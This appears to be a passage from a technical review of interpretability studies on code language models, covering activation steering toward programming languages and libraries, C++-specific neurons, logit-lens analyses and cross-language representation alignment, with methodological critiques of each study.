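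The study used half of the prompts to choose the layer and other settings. This left 81 of the 162 MultiPL-E prompts for the final evaluation of Python and C++, and 50 of the 100 synthetic prompts per condition for each library pair. With 50 prompts, a measured share of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the study can detect large shifts but not small differences between models.

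They computed a direction at every layer and added it at one layer to all tokens in the sequence. They chose the layer where steering produced the most outputs in the target language or library. This rule doesn't account for quality, so it could favour a layer where the model starts many C++ programs but finishes few. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each output matched the target.

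On neutral prompts, the models defaulted to Python. In the library pairs, they likewise favoured common choices such as NumPy and rarely produced Boost or CuPy. Adding a direction shifted outputs substantially toward its target in every model. The effect was strongest in CodeGemma, where steering often almost completely determined the result. Qwen was similarly steerable overall, but it was clearly easier to steer toward common targets than rare ones. The effect was weaker and less even in Llama.

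Steering could also override an explicit request for the other language or library in a pair. This worked most reliably toward PyTorch, TensorFlow, Python, STL and NumPy, and less consistently toward Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen showed the strongest overrides and the largest differences between targets, while Llama's were more moderate. C++ is half of the only language pair, but the text doesn't include it in either group. The percentages appear only in bar charts.

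The researchers varied the steering strength for one combination, Matplotlib and Seaborn in CodeGemma, from 1 to 4.5 times the original difference. Control kept increasing with strength, but beyond a moderate range the outputs became more repetitive or broke off early.

The study doesn't include a random-direction control or unit tests. The control matters because a yes-or-no judge must still classify damaged Python, which is neither good Python nor C++. For the language pair, the researchers could have tested correctness with MultiPL-E's unit tests after adding function names to the prompts. They acknowledge that the judge doesn't fully measure correctness.

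The library pairs also pose different problems for the judge. Seaborn is built on Matplotlib, and most programs that use Boost also use the STL, so both sides of the contrast can appear in one program. CuPy copies much of NumPy's interface, so changing the import line can be most of the switch. The results for these three rare libraries may be weaker partly because each switch is hard to make or to recognise.

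### Defaults and the room they leave

If a model writes Python on 77 of 81 neutral prompts, steering toward Python can raise that count by at most four. An increase that small is hard to distinguish from chance, even if the Python direction is as strong as any other. To measure the direction's effect, a researcher has to start from prompts that rarely produce Python, such as requests for C++, or use the model's probabilities instead of counts.

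Models often have a strong default programming language. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* asked eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, to write initial code for five kinds of project for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most used language in 58% of cases, and no model ever used Rust. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found a strong preference for Python in real ChatGPT conversations where the user had not named a language.

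Models also have default libraries. The preference study gave the models Python tasks and told them to use an external library without naming one. Their responses included NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Other defaults vary by model. For a deep learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch in every response, while Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.2 3B always used TensorFlow. A researcher therefore has to measure the default for the model and prompts being studied, even though Rahman and colleagues cite PyTorch over TensorFlow as a typical default.

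A model's default language can also make one direction look stronger than another. Suppose a model chooses only between Python and C++ and writes Python 95% of the time. Two directions each raise the log-odds of their target (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other language) by 2.3. Steering toward Python raises its share from 95% to 99.5%, while steering toward C++ raises its share from 5% to 34%. Python looks far easier to induce if we compare final shares, but C++ looks easier if we compare changes in share, even though both directions change the log-odds equally. The finding that rare targets are harder to induce under neutral prompts could therefore reflect the model's initial probabilities rather than weaker directions. Reporting the log-odds before and after steering would help separate these explanations.

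Asking a model which language it prefers doesn't reliably reveal its default either. In the preference study, the languages and libraries that models recommended only weakly predicted the ones they used.

### One C++ neuron and a contested default

Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, tried to steer models toward C++ for scientific software. They wrote 84 tasks that name no language, such as solving a system of equations by Gauss–Seidel iteration. Five models answered each task 25 times. The prompt asked only for the name of the best language, chosen from Python, C++, Julia and Java. The summary gives these shares in percent:

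| Model | Python | Java | Julia | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8 | 76.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.8 | 0 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.5 | 0 | 35.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.4 | 0 | 17.9 | 4.8 |

The first row conflicts with another passage in the paper, in which the 3B model chose Python in about 70% to 80% of its answers on nearly every task and Java in at most about 30%. A difference in counting can't explain the conflict. All the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of tasks (for the 3B model, 64 of 84 for Java and 20 for Python), so the summary probably counts the most frequent answer for each task. But if Python had about 70% of the answers on nearly every task, it would be the most frequent answer on nearly all 84 tasks, not 20. Two later passages also describe Java as the preference of the 3B model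 or of small models, so Java is the more likely default, but only the raw answers could settle it.

The researchers looked for a neuron whose weights, decoded as if they were a hidden state, gave the token "CPP" an unusually high probability. In the 3B model, the best match was in the last layer. Amplifying it raised C++ from under 10% to nearly 100% on many tasks. Amplifying a neuron chosen for "Python" brought Python close to 100%. That is a gain of roughly 75 points if the model's default was Java, but only about 25 if it was Python.

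The steered run may also have used a different prompt from the baseline. The appendix lists one prompt for naming a language and another for activation tests, which asks for code in one of the four languages. If the baseline used the first prompt and the steered run used the second, the difference in prompts could have caused part of the change.

In a separate test, the model had to write code in either Python or C++. Without steering, it chose C++ about 73% of the time, so steering could add at most about 27 percentage points. With the neuron amplified, it chose C++ in 80% to 100% of its answers on almost every task. The researchers identified the language from the label at the start of the code block. The neuron was in the last layer and was chosen for its link to the token "CPP", so it could have produced this result by changing the label, after which the model would continue in that language.

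Sharma and Raman did not validate the generated code. One steered program contains the line `double N_Bohr_Q *= 0;`, which isn't valid C++. The unsteered Python program for the same task also has a syntax error, so the invalid C++ line doesn't prove that steering made the code worse. Measuring that effect would require comparing the share of working programs before and after steering.

### Four clusters and a probe at each layer

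The neuron method was sensitive to the prompt and the model, so Sharma and Raman developed a second one. For each training task, they requested a C++ solution and a Python solution and took the difference between the activations at the last token. For the 3B model, they sorted these differences into four clusters instead of averaging them all into one direction. One cluster consisted mainly of simple tasks such as binary search. During generation, a probe at each layer picks a cluster, and the method adds that cluster's average difference to the hidden state. They then refined the probes with further training.

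The idea is reasonable if the difference between C++ and Python depends on the task, but the main results measure how often the probes pick the right cluster. Refinement raised the 3B model's average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.6%, and its accuracy in layers 0 to 6 from 0% to 61.5%. All four clusters come from C++ minus Python, so even a wrong choice may push the model toward C++, and a right one may be too weak to change the output.

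The improvement in the early layers could come from a probe that predicts the same cluster for every input. The test set is 30% of 84 tasks, or about 26. If 16 of those belong to one cluster, always predicting that cluster gives 61.5% accuracy. If three of the four clusters occur in the test set, the average F1 score over those three is 0.254. The paper reports exactly these two values. The average accuracy over all layers would then be lower than the accuracy of this constant prediction. In the 70B model, which had three clusters, refined probes were right 19.1% of the time, less than the 33% expected by chance.

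The evidence about generated code is much thinner. The researchers tried two prompts and report that repeated trials gave only C++. The solver shown for the 3B model frees its solution without returning or printing it, unless the system has just one equation. Comparing how often the clustered method, a single average direction and a plain request for C++ produce working C++ programs would show whether the clusters help. The plain request may be hard to beat, because in Kumar and colleagues' template prompts, a comment naming the language was enough to determine which language's keywords the model favoured in all 15 combinations of base model and target language.

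### What a successful vector controls

If steering makes `#include` the first token of an answer, the model will probably continue in C++ without further steering. A vector that only promotes openings such as `#include` or `fn` can therefore change the language of whole programs, and it would pass tests that use either neutral or conflicting prompts.

In late layers, adding a vector to the hidden state changes the logits almost directly. If `def` has a probability of 99% and `#include` has 1%, their logits differ by 4.6. A vector that shifts this difference by 6.9 in favor of `#include` raises the probability of `#include` to 91%, even if the vector carries no other information about C++.

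Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar possibility with multiple-choice answers in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They computed a direction from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the direction. If the direction represented "expected", it should favour whichever letter now had that meaning. Under the original labels, steering moved the score gap between the target and its opposite by 4.63. Under the five other assignments, it moved the gap between the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13, and the gap between the letters that now had the target and opposite meanings by −0.97 to 2.18. So the direction followed the original letters more than the concept.

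They also split the direction into a part that affects the logits of the answer letters and a remainder. The first part made up only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. A high cosine between two language directions is therefore weak evidence that they steer alike, because a small component can produce nearly all of the effect. When they computed the direction just before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The result depends on the task and the model. Steering followed the meaning on another dataset about moral judgements, and it also did so in Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset about logical relations between sentences.

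Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a vector that seemed to repair a reasoning error. Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" even when two sentences contradicted each other, and steering at layer 13 of 16 corrected every contradiction. But the same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions where "entailment" was right, and all the errors were false contradictions. Adding a constant to the logits of the labels gave the same accuracy as steering on each task they compared. Steering only at the final label was enough for the full correction, while steering only during the reasoning before it corrected nothing.

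According to the text, no strength corrected the contradictions without harming the other answers, but this conflicts with a table that shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths of 0.25 to 1.0. The collapse to 40.4% was measured at a strength of 1.5. If the table is right, the vector did more than force a label at the lower strengths.

These ideas suggest the following tests of a C++ direction. The last column of the table refers to the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Sharma and Raman.

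| Test | If the vector only promotes an opening | If it carries more about C++ | In either code study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer on neutral prompts | More C++ | More C++ | Yes, both |
| Steer against a request for Python | More C++ if the push is large enough | The same | Yes, Rahman and colleagues only |
| Raise the logits of C++ openings instead of steering | As much working C++ as with steering | Perhaps less | No |
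| Remove the part of the vector that affects those logits | No more C++ than without steering | Some of the effect remains | No |
| Steer while the model continues a correct C++ program | No benefit, perhaps a stray `#include` | The code stays correct | No |
| Ask for the value of `7 / 2` without other code | Still 3.5 | A shift toward 3 | No |

The first two tests can't distinguish the explanations. Of the others, the `7 / 2` question is the most demanding, because neither answer is an opening token. A shift toward 3 would suggest that the direction affects how the model interprets code, provided that steering toward a language with Python's division rule, such as JavaScript, doesn't cause the same shift. No shift would be less informative, since the model might represent the division rule elsewhere. Gao and colleagues and Yuan and Vlachos didn't study programming languages, and the experiments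 that steer type predictions from one language to another address a different question.

Even a vector with the right content may not work on every prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, again without code. For each question, they measured how much the logit difference between the two answers changed as they increased the steering strength. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when computing the vector.

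Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. The correlation was weak, but it suggests that steering toward rare targets, such as code that uses Boost, may be difficult because the model seldom writes them. A steering study of programming languages should therefore report the change for each problem as well as the average. If the C++ direction increases the use of C++ on numerical tasks but reduces it on string tasks, the overall share of C++ would not show this.

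## Separating what is specific to one language from what languages share

Researchers find a language direction by holding the task fixed and changing the language, which cancels whatever the two languages share. To find what they share, researchers compare programs in different languages and vary the problem instead. Suppose the hidden states for `count_above` in Python are closer to those for `count_above` in Rust than to those for a Rust function that reverses strings. Then the hidden states carry information about the problem that remains when the language changes.

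### Same problem against different problems

Let $h_i^A$ be the hidden state for problem $i$ in language $A$. The score for languages $A$ and $B$ is the mean cosine between solutions to the same problem minus the mean cosine between solutions to different problems:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\cos(h_i^A, h_i^B) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,\cos(h_i^A, h_j^B).$$

The six invented hidden states from the first section give three same-problem pairs and six different-problem pairs. The result depends on which average the researcher subtracts from the hidden states beforehand:

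| Subtracted first | Same problem | Different problems | Score | Problems whose own pair is closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1 of 3 |
| The average of all six | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.96 | 1 of 3 |
| Each language's own average | 0.99 | −0.48 | 1.47 | 3 of 3 |

Without subtraction, Python doubling at (1, 2) is closer in direction to Rust string reversal at (6, 8) than to Rust doubling at (5, 3). Subtracting each language's own average removes the shift between the languages, and every program then matches its translation. The cosines between different problems are negative partly because the sample is tiny. With $N$ unrelated problems, subtracting each language's average pushes these cosines to about $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.5 for three problems and close to zero for several hundred.

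### Why a high cosine can mean little

The large component that hidden states have in common affects these cosines too. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of four perpendicular parts. One is common to all code, and the other three, each of length 1, belong to the problem, the language and the individual program. The table compares two layers that differ only in the length of the common part:

| Length of the common part | Same problem | Different problems | Score | Score without the common part |
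|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Both layers hold the same information about the problem. A researcher who looks only at same-problem pairs would call the upper layer more abstract, because its cosine is 0.93 rather than 0.71. The score without centring favours the lower layer, because a large common part pushes all the cosines close together. The researcher therefore has to remove the common part as well as compare with different-problem pairs. In the models that Diera and colleagues studied, random pairs had an average cosine of up to 0.98 at some layers, so a same-problem cosine of 0.9 may not be unusual.

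Diera and colleagues computed the score at every layer after removing the pool's average. For each contest problem and language, they kept the shortest accepted solution, which averaged 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. Restricting the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters reduced the largest ratio between two languages' average lengths from 6.1 to 1.6. It also discarded 77% of the Rust programs, so the result for Rust describes unusually short programs.

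The score was positive across the relevant layers and highest from the middle layers to fairly late ones. In the same models, a probe could identify the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer. A hidden state can therefore encode both what languages share and what is specific to one of them, so a high score doesn't mean information about the language has been lost.

Two solutions to the same problem may also share text. Even contestants who choose their own variable names have to print the same required words, and they may use the same constants. Computing the same score from token counts gives a baseline. Renaming the variables in only one of the two languages tests for this too, because a score that depends on shared names would then fall.

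### English words and code keywords in the middle layers

The score can show that two hidden states are similar, but not what they have in common. To look for this shared content, Kargaran and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate hidden state as if it came from the last layer. They applied it to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated code between seven languages.

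At each position and layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and checked them against an English dictionary and keyword lists for 22 programming languages, which also include the names of built-in functions and types. They kept only words that the tokenizer represents as a single token. After each prediction they gave the model the correct token, so that an early mistake would not affect the rest of the translation.

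In the first half of the layers, English words and code keywords had almost no probability. Their probabilities began to rise sharply around layer 15 and at first exceeded that of the correct next token. The correct token's probability kept growing, and the other two declined after it passed them. Even in the last layer, the highest-ranked English word and code keyword were typically near second or third place. The output language's keywords were the most prominent of any single programming language, followed by those of popular languages such as C++ and C#. The input language had less influence.

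When CodeLlama translated one Java loop into Rust, which writes a range with `..`, its intermediate layers favoured words such as "range", "until" and "interval". None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust, but they describe what the loop has to do, so the model may represent the idea of a range before it produces Rust's notation.

### What the keyword lists can distort

C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword lists, as Kargaran and colleagues point out. If a model's top ten were random words, a list of 90 keywords would match three times as often as a list of 30. A longer list is also more likely to include a highly ranked word, which improves the language's best keyword rank. Shared keywords add to the problem, since `return` counts for every language that has it. The prominence of C++ and C# is therefore weak evidence that the model favors them.

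List size doesn't explain why the output language outweighs the input language. The 42 translation directions use each of the seven languages six times as input and six times as output, so each list appears equally often in both roles. This advantage is unsurprising, though, because the logit lens decodes predictions and the prompt asks for code in the output language.

The comparison between English and code is the least balanced. An English dictionary is much larger than any keyword list, and many code keywords are also English words. To compare programming languages more fairly, a researcher could draw the same number of words from each list and count only those that belong to just one language. For English against code, the researcher could compare the dictionary with random sets of equally common tokens. Even then, many correct tokens are variable names, numbers or punctuation, which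 appear in none of the lists.

### Which languages align best

Kargaran and colleagues also measured alignment without keywords. Their measure, MEXA, takes the cosine between every snippet in one language and every snippet in another. The score, shown in the last column of the first table above, is the share of problems for which the true pair has a higher cosine than any false pair involving either snippet. MEXA therefore takes different-problem pairs into account, but not how much higher the true pair's cosine is.

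C# aligned best overall in both models, though its lead over Java and the other C-family languages was very small. Python was among the least aligned. Python and PHP both aligned best with JavaScript rather than C#. Average alignment rose through most of the network and reached about 0.9 near the end.

This is good evidence that the models keep matching solutions close together. It is weaker evidence that C# has a special role, because the GeeksforGeeks programs share so much text, and C#, Java and C++ also share much of their syntax. If token counts alone put C# first, we would not need to refer to what the model has learned to explain the ranking. The comparison also did not match program lengths or remove the common part of the hidden states.

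### The concept layers of two models

Yin and colleagues looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of how it is written. They used functions in five languages from HumanEval-X and averaged each function's hidden states over its tokens. First, they replaced the variable names with random strings, reran the unit tests to check that the function still worked, and measured the cosine between the averages for the two versions. They also compared solutions to the same problem in different languages. Finally, they trained a probe at each layer to predict a token's grammatical role, such as part of a loop or a function definition.

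| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity after renaming | Layers 8 to 15 | Layers 31 to 43 |
| Highest similarity across languages | Layers 8 to 15 | Layers 31 to 43 |
| Grammatical role hardest to read | Around layer 9 | Around layer 36 |
| Best layer for detecting equivalent programs | Layer 9 (F1 of 0.823) | Layer 38 (F1 of about 0.86) |

They call these bands concept layers. But they measured cross-language similarity by averaging the raw cosines of same-problem pairs only, without subtracting a common component or comparing with pairs from different problems. A band of high similarity could therefore be one where all programs have similar representations, as in the invented layers above. Similarity was also fairly high in the earliest layers, where the grammar probe did best, so the cosine reflects more than abstraction.

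The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment that does include programs that do different things. Yin and colleagues classified two programs as equivalent if the cosine between their averaged hidden states exceeded a cutoff chosen on separate data. Asking the models directly gave lower F1 scores, 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen. The cosine method performed best inside the bands in both models, so the bands are unlikely to be only an effect of the common component. Other layers may still contain the information, because removing the common component might improve their scores.

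Results from two studies of Llama 3.1 8B give a reason to suspect this. Kargaran and colleagues found that alignment kept rising long after layer 15, while Yin and colleagues found that the average cosine fell. Both could happen if the language-specific parts of the hidden states grow in late layers. The cosine between a Python function and its Java version would then drop, but the Java version could still be closer to the function than any other Java program. The two studies also used different programs and averaged over tokens differently. Running the centred score on both sets of programs would show whether shared information peaks in layers 8 to 15 or only stops dominating the cosine after them.

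### Does one language serve as an intermediate?

Several researchers have proposed that models convert every input into one preferred language internally. The idea comes from work on natural languages. As Diera and colleagues recount, Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that the intermediate layers of Llama 2 decoded to English words even when the prompt was in another language. Kargaran and colleagues found that models also go through English when they write code, with keywords from other programming languages mixed in.

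For programming languages, the candidate depends on the method. C# leads on alignment. *Beyond Language Boundaries*, which compared languages using embedding models, places Go at the centre. In studies of behaviour, the candidate is Python. According to Diera and colleagues, Moumoula and colleagues (2026) found that when models write in the wrong language, they tend to use Python, and Yang and colleagues (2026) found that adding Python to the training data helps other languages, but adding other languages doesn't help Python.

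In September 2026, Diera and colleagues tested these claims after matching program length and subtracting the average hidden state, and found no single centre. Python and Ruby were consistently close, and C and C++ were close in two of the three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English problem descriptions, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest from them.

Shared words don't explain the ranking for English. Java programs shared the most words with the descriptions, yet Java ranked near the bottom. This held after Diera and colleagues removed common English words and programming keywords from the word comparison. They filtered only that comparison, so the hidden states still reflect keywords, and C and C++ may be close largely because of their syntax.

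They then tested how well each language works as a meeting point for two others. To test Ruby as a meeting point for Java and Go, for example, they learned a rotation that brings Java programs as close as possible to Ruby solutions of the same problems, and another for Go. They applied both rotations to 100 new problems and ranked the Go programs by their similarity to each Java program. If Ruby is a good meeting point, the Go program that solves the same problem should rank near the top. For each pair of languages, they ranked the candidate meeting points from best to worst, and the table gives the average ranks over all three models.

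| Meeting point | Code to code (no preference = 5) | English to code (no preference = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 4.36 | 4.84 |
| C++ | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| JavaScript | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Ruby | 4.55 | 2.43 |
| Java | 4.61 | 6.77 |
| Go | 4.81 | 6.83 |
| C | 5.01 | 6.51 |
| Kotlin | 5.02 | 6.08 |
| C# | 5.08 | 7.10 |
| Python | 5.90 | 3.23 |
| Rust | 6.97 | 8.09 |

Between programming languages, most candidates had an average rank close to 5, which is what each would average if none had an advantage. The leader also changed with the number of dimensions kept before fitting the rotations, from Ruby at low numbers to PHP at high ones. Between English and code, Ruby came first and Python second regardless of the number of dimensions. Both kept their places in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, though Python led C++ there by only 0.02 ranks.

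Retrieval was poor in absolute terms. The reciprocal of the correct program's rank averaged at most 0.221 between programming languages and 0.141 from English, compared with 0.05 for a random order of 100 programs. Diera and colleagues also report that going through a meeting point worked better than matching English to code directly. But the direct comparison used no learned rotation, so fitting one may account for the improvement. A rotation learned directly from English to Go would be a fairer baseline.

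These results are evidence against any single language, whether C#, Go or Python, being the centre. Python may be prominent in models' behaviour because it lies near English, and requests for code are usually written in English. Moumoula and colleagues favour another explanation, that Python is frequent in the training data. The two explanations are hard to separate, because frequent pairing of English and Python in training could also be why Python lies near English.

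None of these measurements shows that a model passes through an intermediate language, and Diera and colleagues say explicitly that theirs don't. Researchers apply the rotations from outside the model, so the shared space they produce may not be one the model uses. The logit lens has a similar limitation. It can express a hidden state only in tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a representation of "range" that belonged to no language would probably still decode to the English word. To support the claim that Java-to-Rust translation goes through English, a researcher would have to remove what is specific to English in the middle layers and find that translation gets worse than it does after an equally large change in another direction.

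### Type prediction in Python and TypeScript

The strongest causal evidence that models share representations between programming languages comes from a narrow task, predicting missing type annotations. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, gave models this task in Python and TypeScript, where annotations are optional, and tested whether a steering vector computed from one language could correct errors in the other.

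They started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the prediction became wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one Python program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made StarCoderBase-1B predict a made-up type, `Repository`, instead of `dict`.

The steering vector is the mean hidden state on the original programs minus the mean on the edited ones, at the last token of the prompt. Both sides are in the same language, so this is not a language direction. It should contain whatever distinguishes successful predictions from failed ones. Lucchetti and Guha added it at layers 10 to 14 and tested it on edited versions of other programs. Every test program was one the model had got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. The columns show the source of the vector:

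| Edits | On Python: Python | On Python: TypeScript | On Python: random | On TypeScript: TypeScript | On TypeScript: Python | On TypeScript: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Rename types and variables | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
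| Rename types, remove annotations | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| All edits | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

For renamed types, transfer between the languages was almost complete. The TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the Python errors, and the Python vector did slightly better on TypeScript than the TypeScript vector did. Lucchetti and Guha describe steering across languages as nearly as effective as steering within one, but this doesn't hold for every kind of edit. With all edits combined, a vector from the other language gave only a little over half the improvement over a random vector that a same-language vector gave. For renamed variables, the Python vector did worse on TypeScript than a random one.

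A vector that only made particular answers more likely would not transfer this well. Python's text type is `str` and TypeScript's is `string`, so raising the probability of one doesn't help in the other language. The researchers also limited how often each type could occur, and the Python results did not depend on a few common types.

The vector could still represent something less specific than type prediction. The edits put arbitrary names into programs in both languages, so the difference between the original and edited programs may partly be that the edited code looks odd. The large effect for renamed types would be consistent with a vector that reduces the effect of such names on the model. The two languages would then still share a representation, but not one of types. It would help distinguish these explanations to compute the vector from TypeScript programs with one style of replacement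 names and test it on Python programs with another. It would also help to test a vector for unusual names computed from a task that doesn't involve types.

In November 2025, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) published an extended study under the same title, covering five models from four families. When the vectors and tests were both in TypeScript, steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of the errors when all edits were combined, and up to 80% when types were renamed. They again report that the vectors work across the two languages. Unlike steering, putting solved examples in the prompt made little difference on the same kind of errors. Each test set had 100 programs, so a result of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

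This extends the finding beyond StarCoderBase, but the researchers and the two languages are the same. Python and TypeScript are also unusually similar for this task, since both write an argument's type after its name and a colon. Lucchetti and Guha mention Luau and Typed Racket as other languages with optional types, but models already perform very poorly on them. Typed Racket would be the more demanding test because its syntax is much further from Python's.
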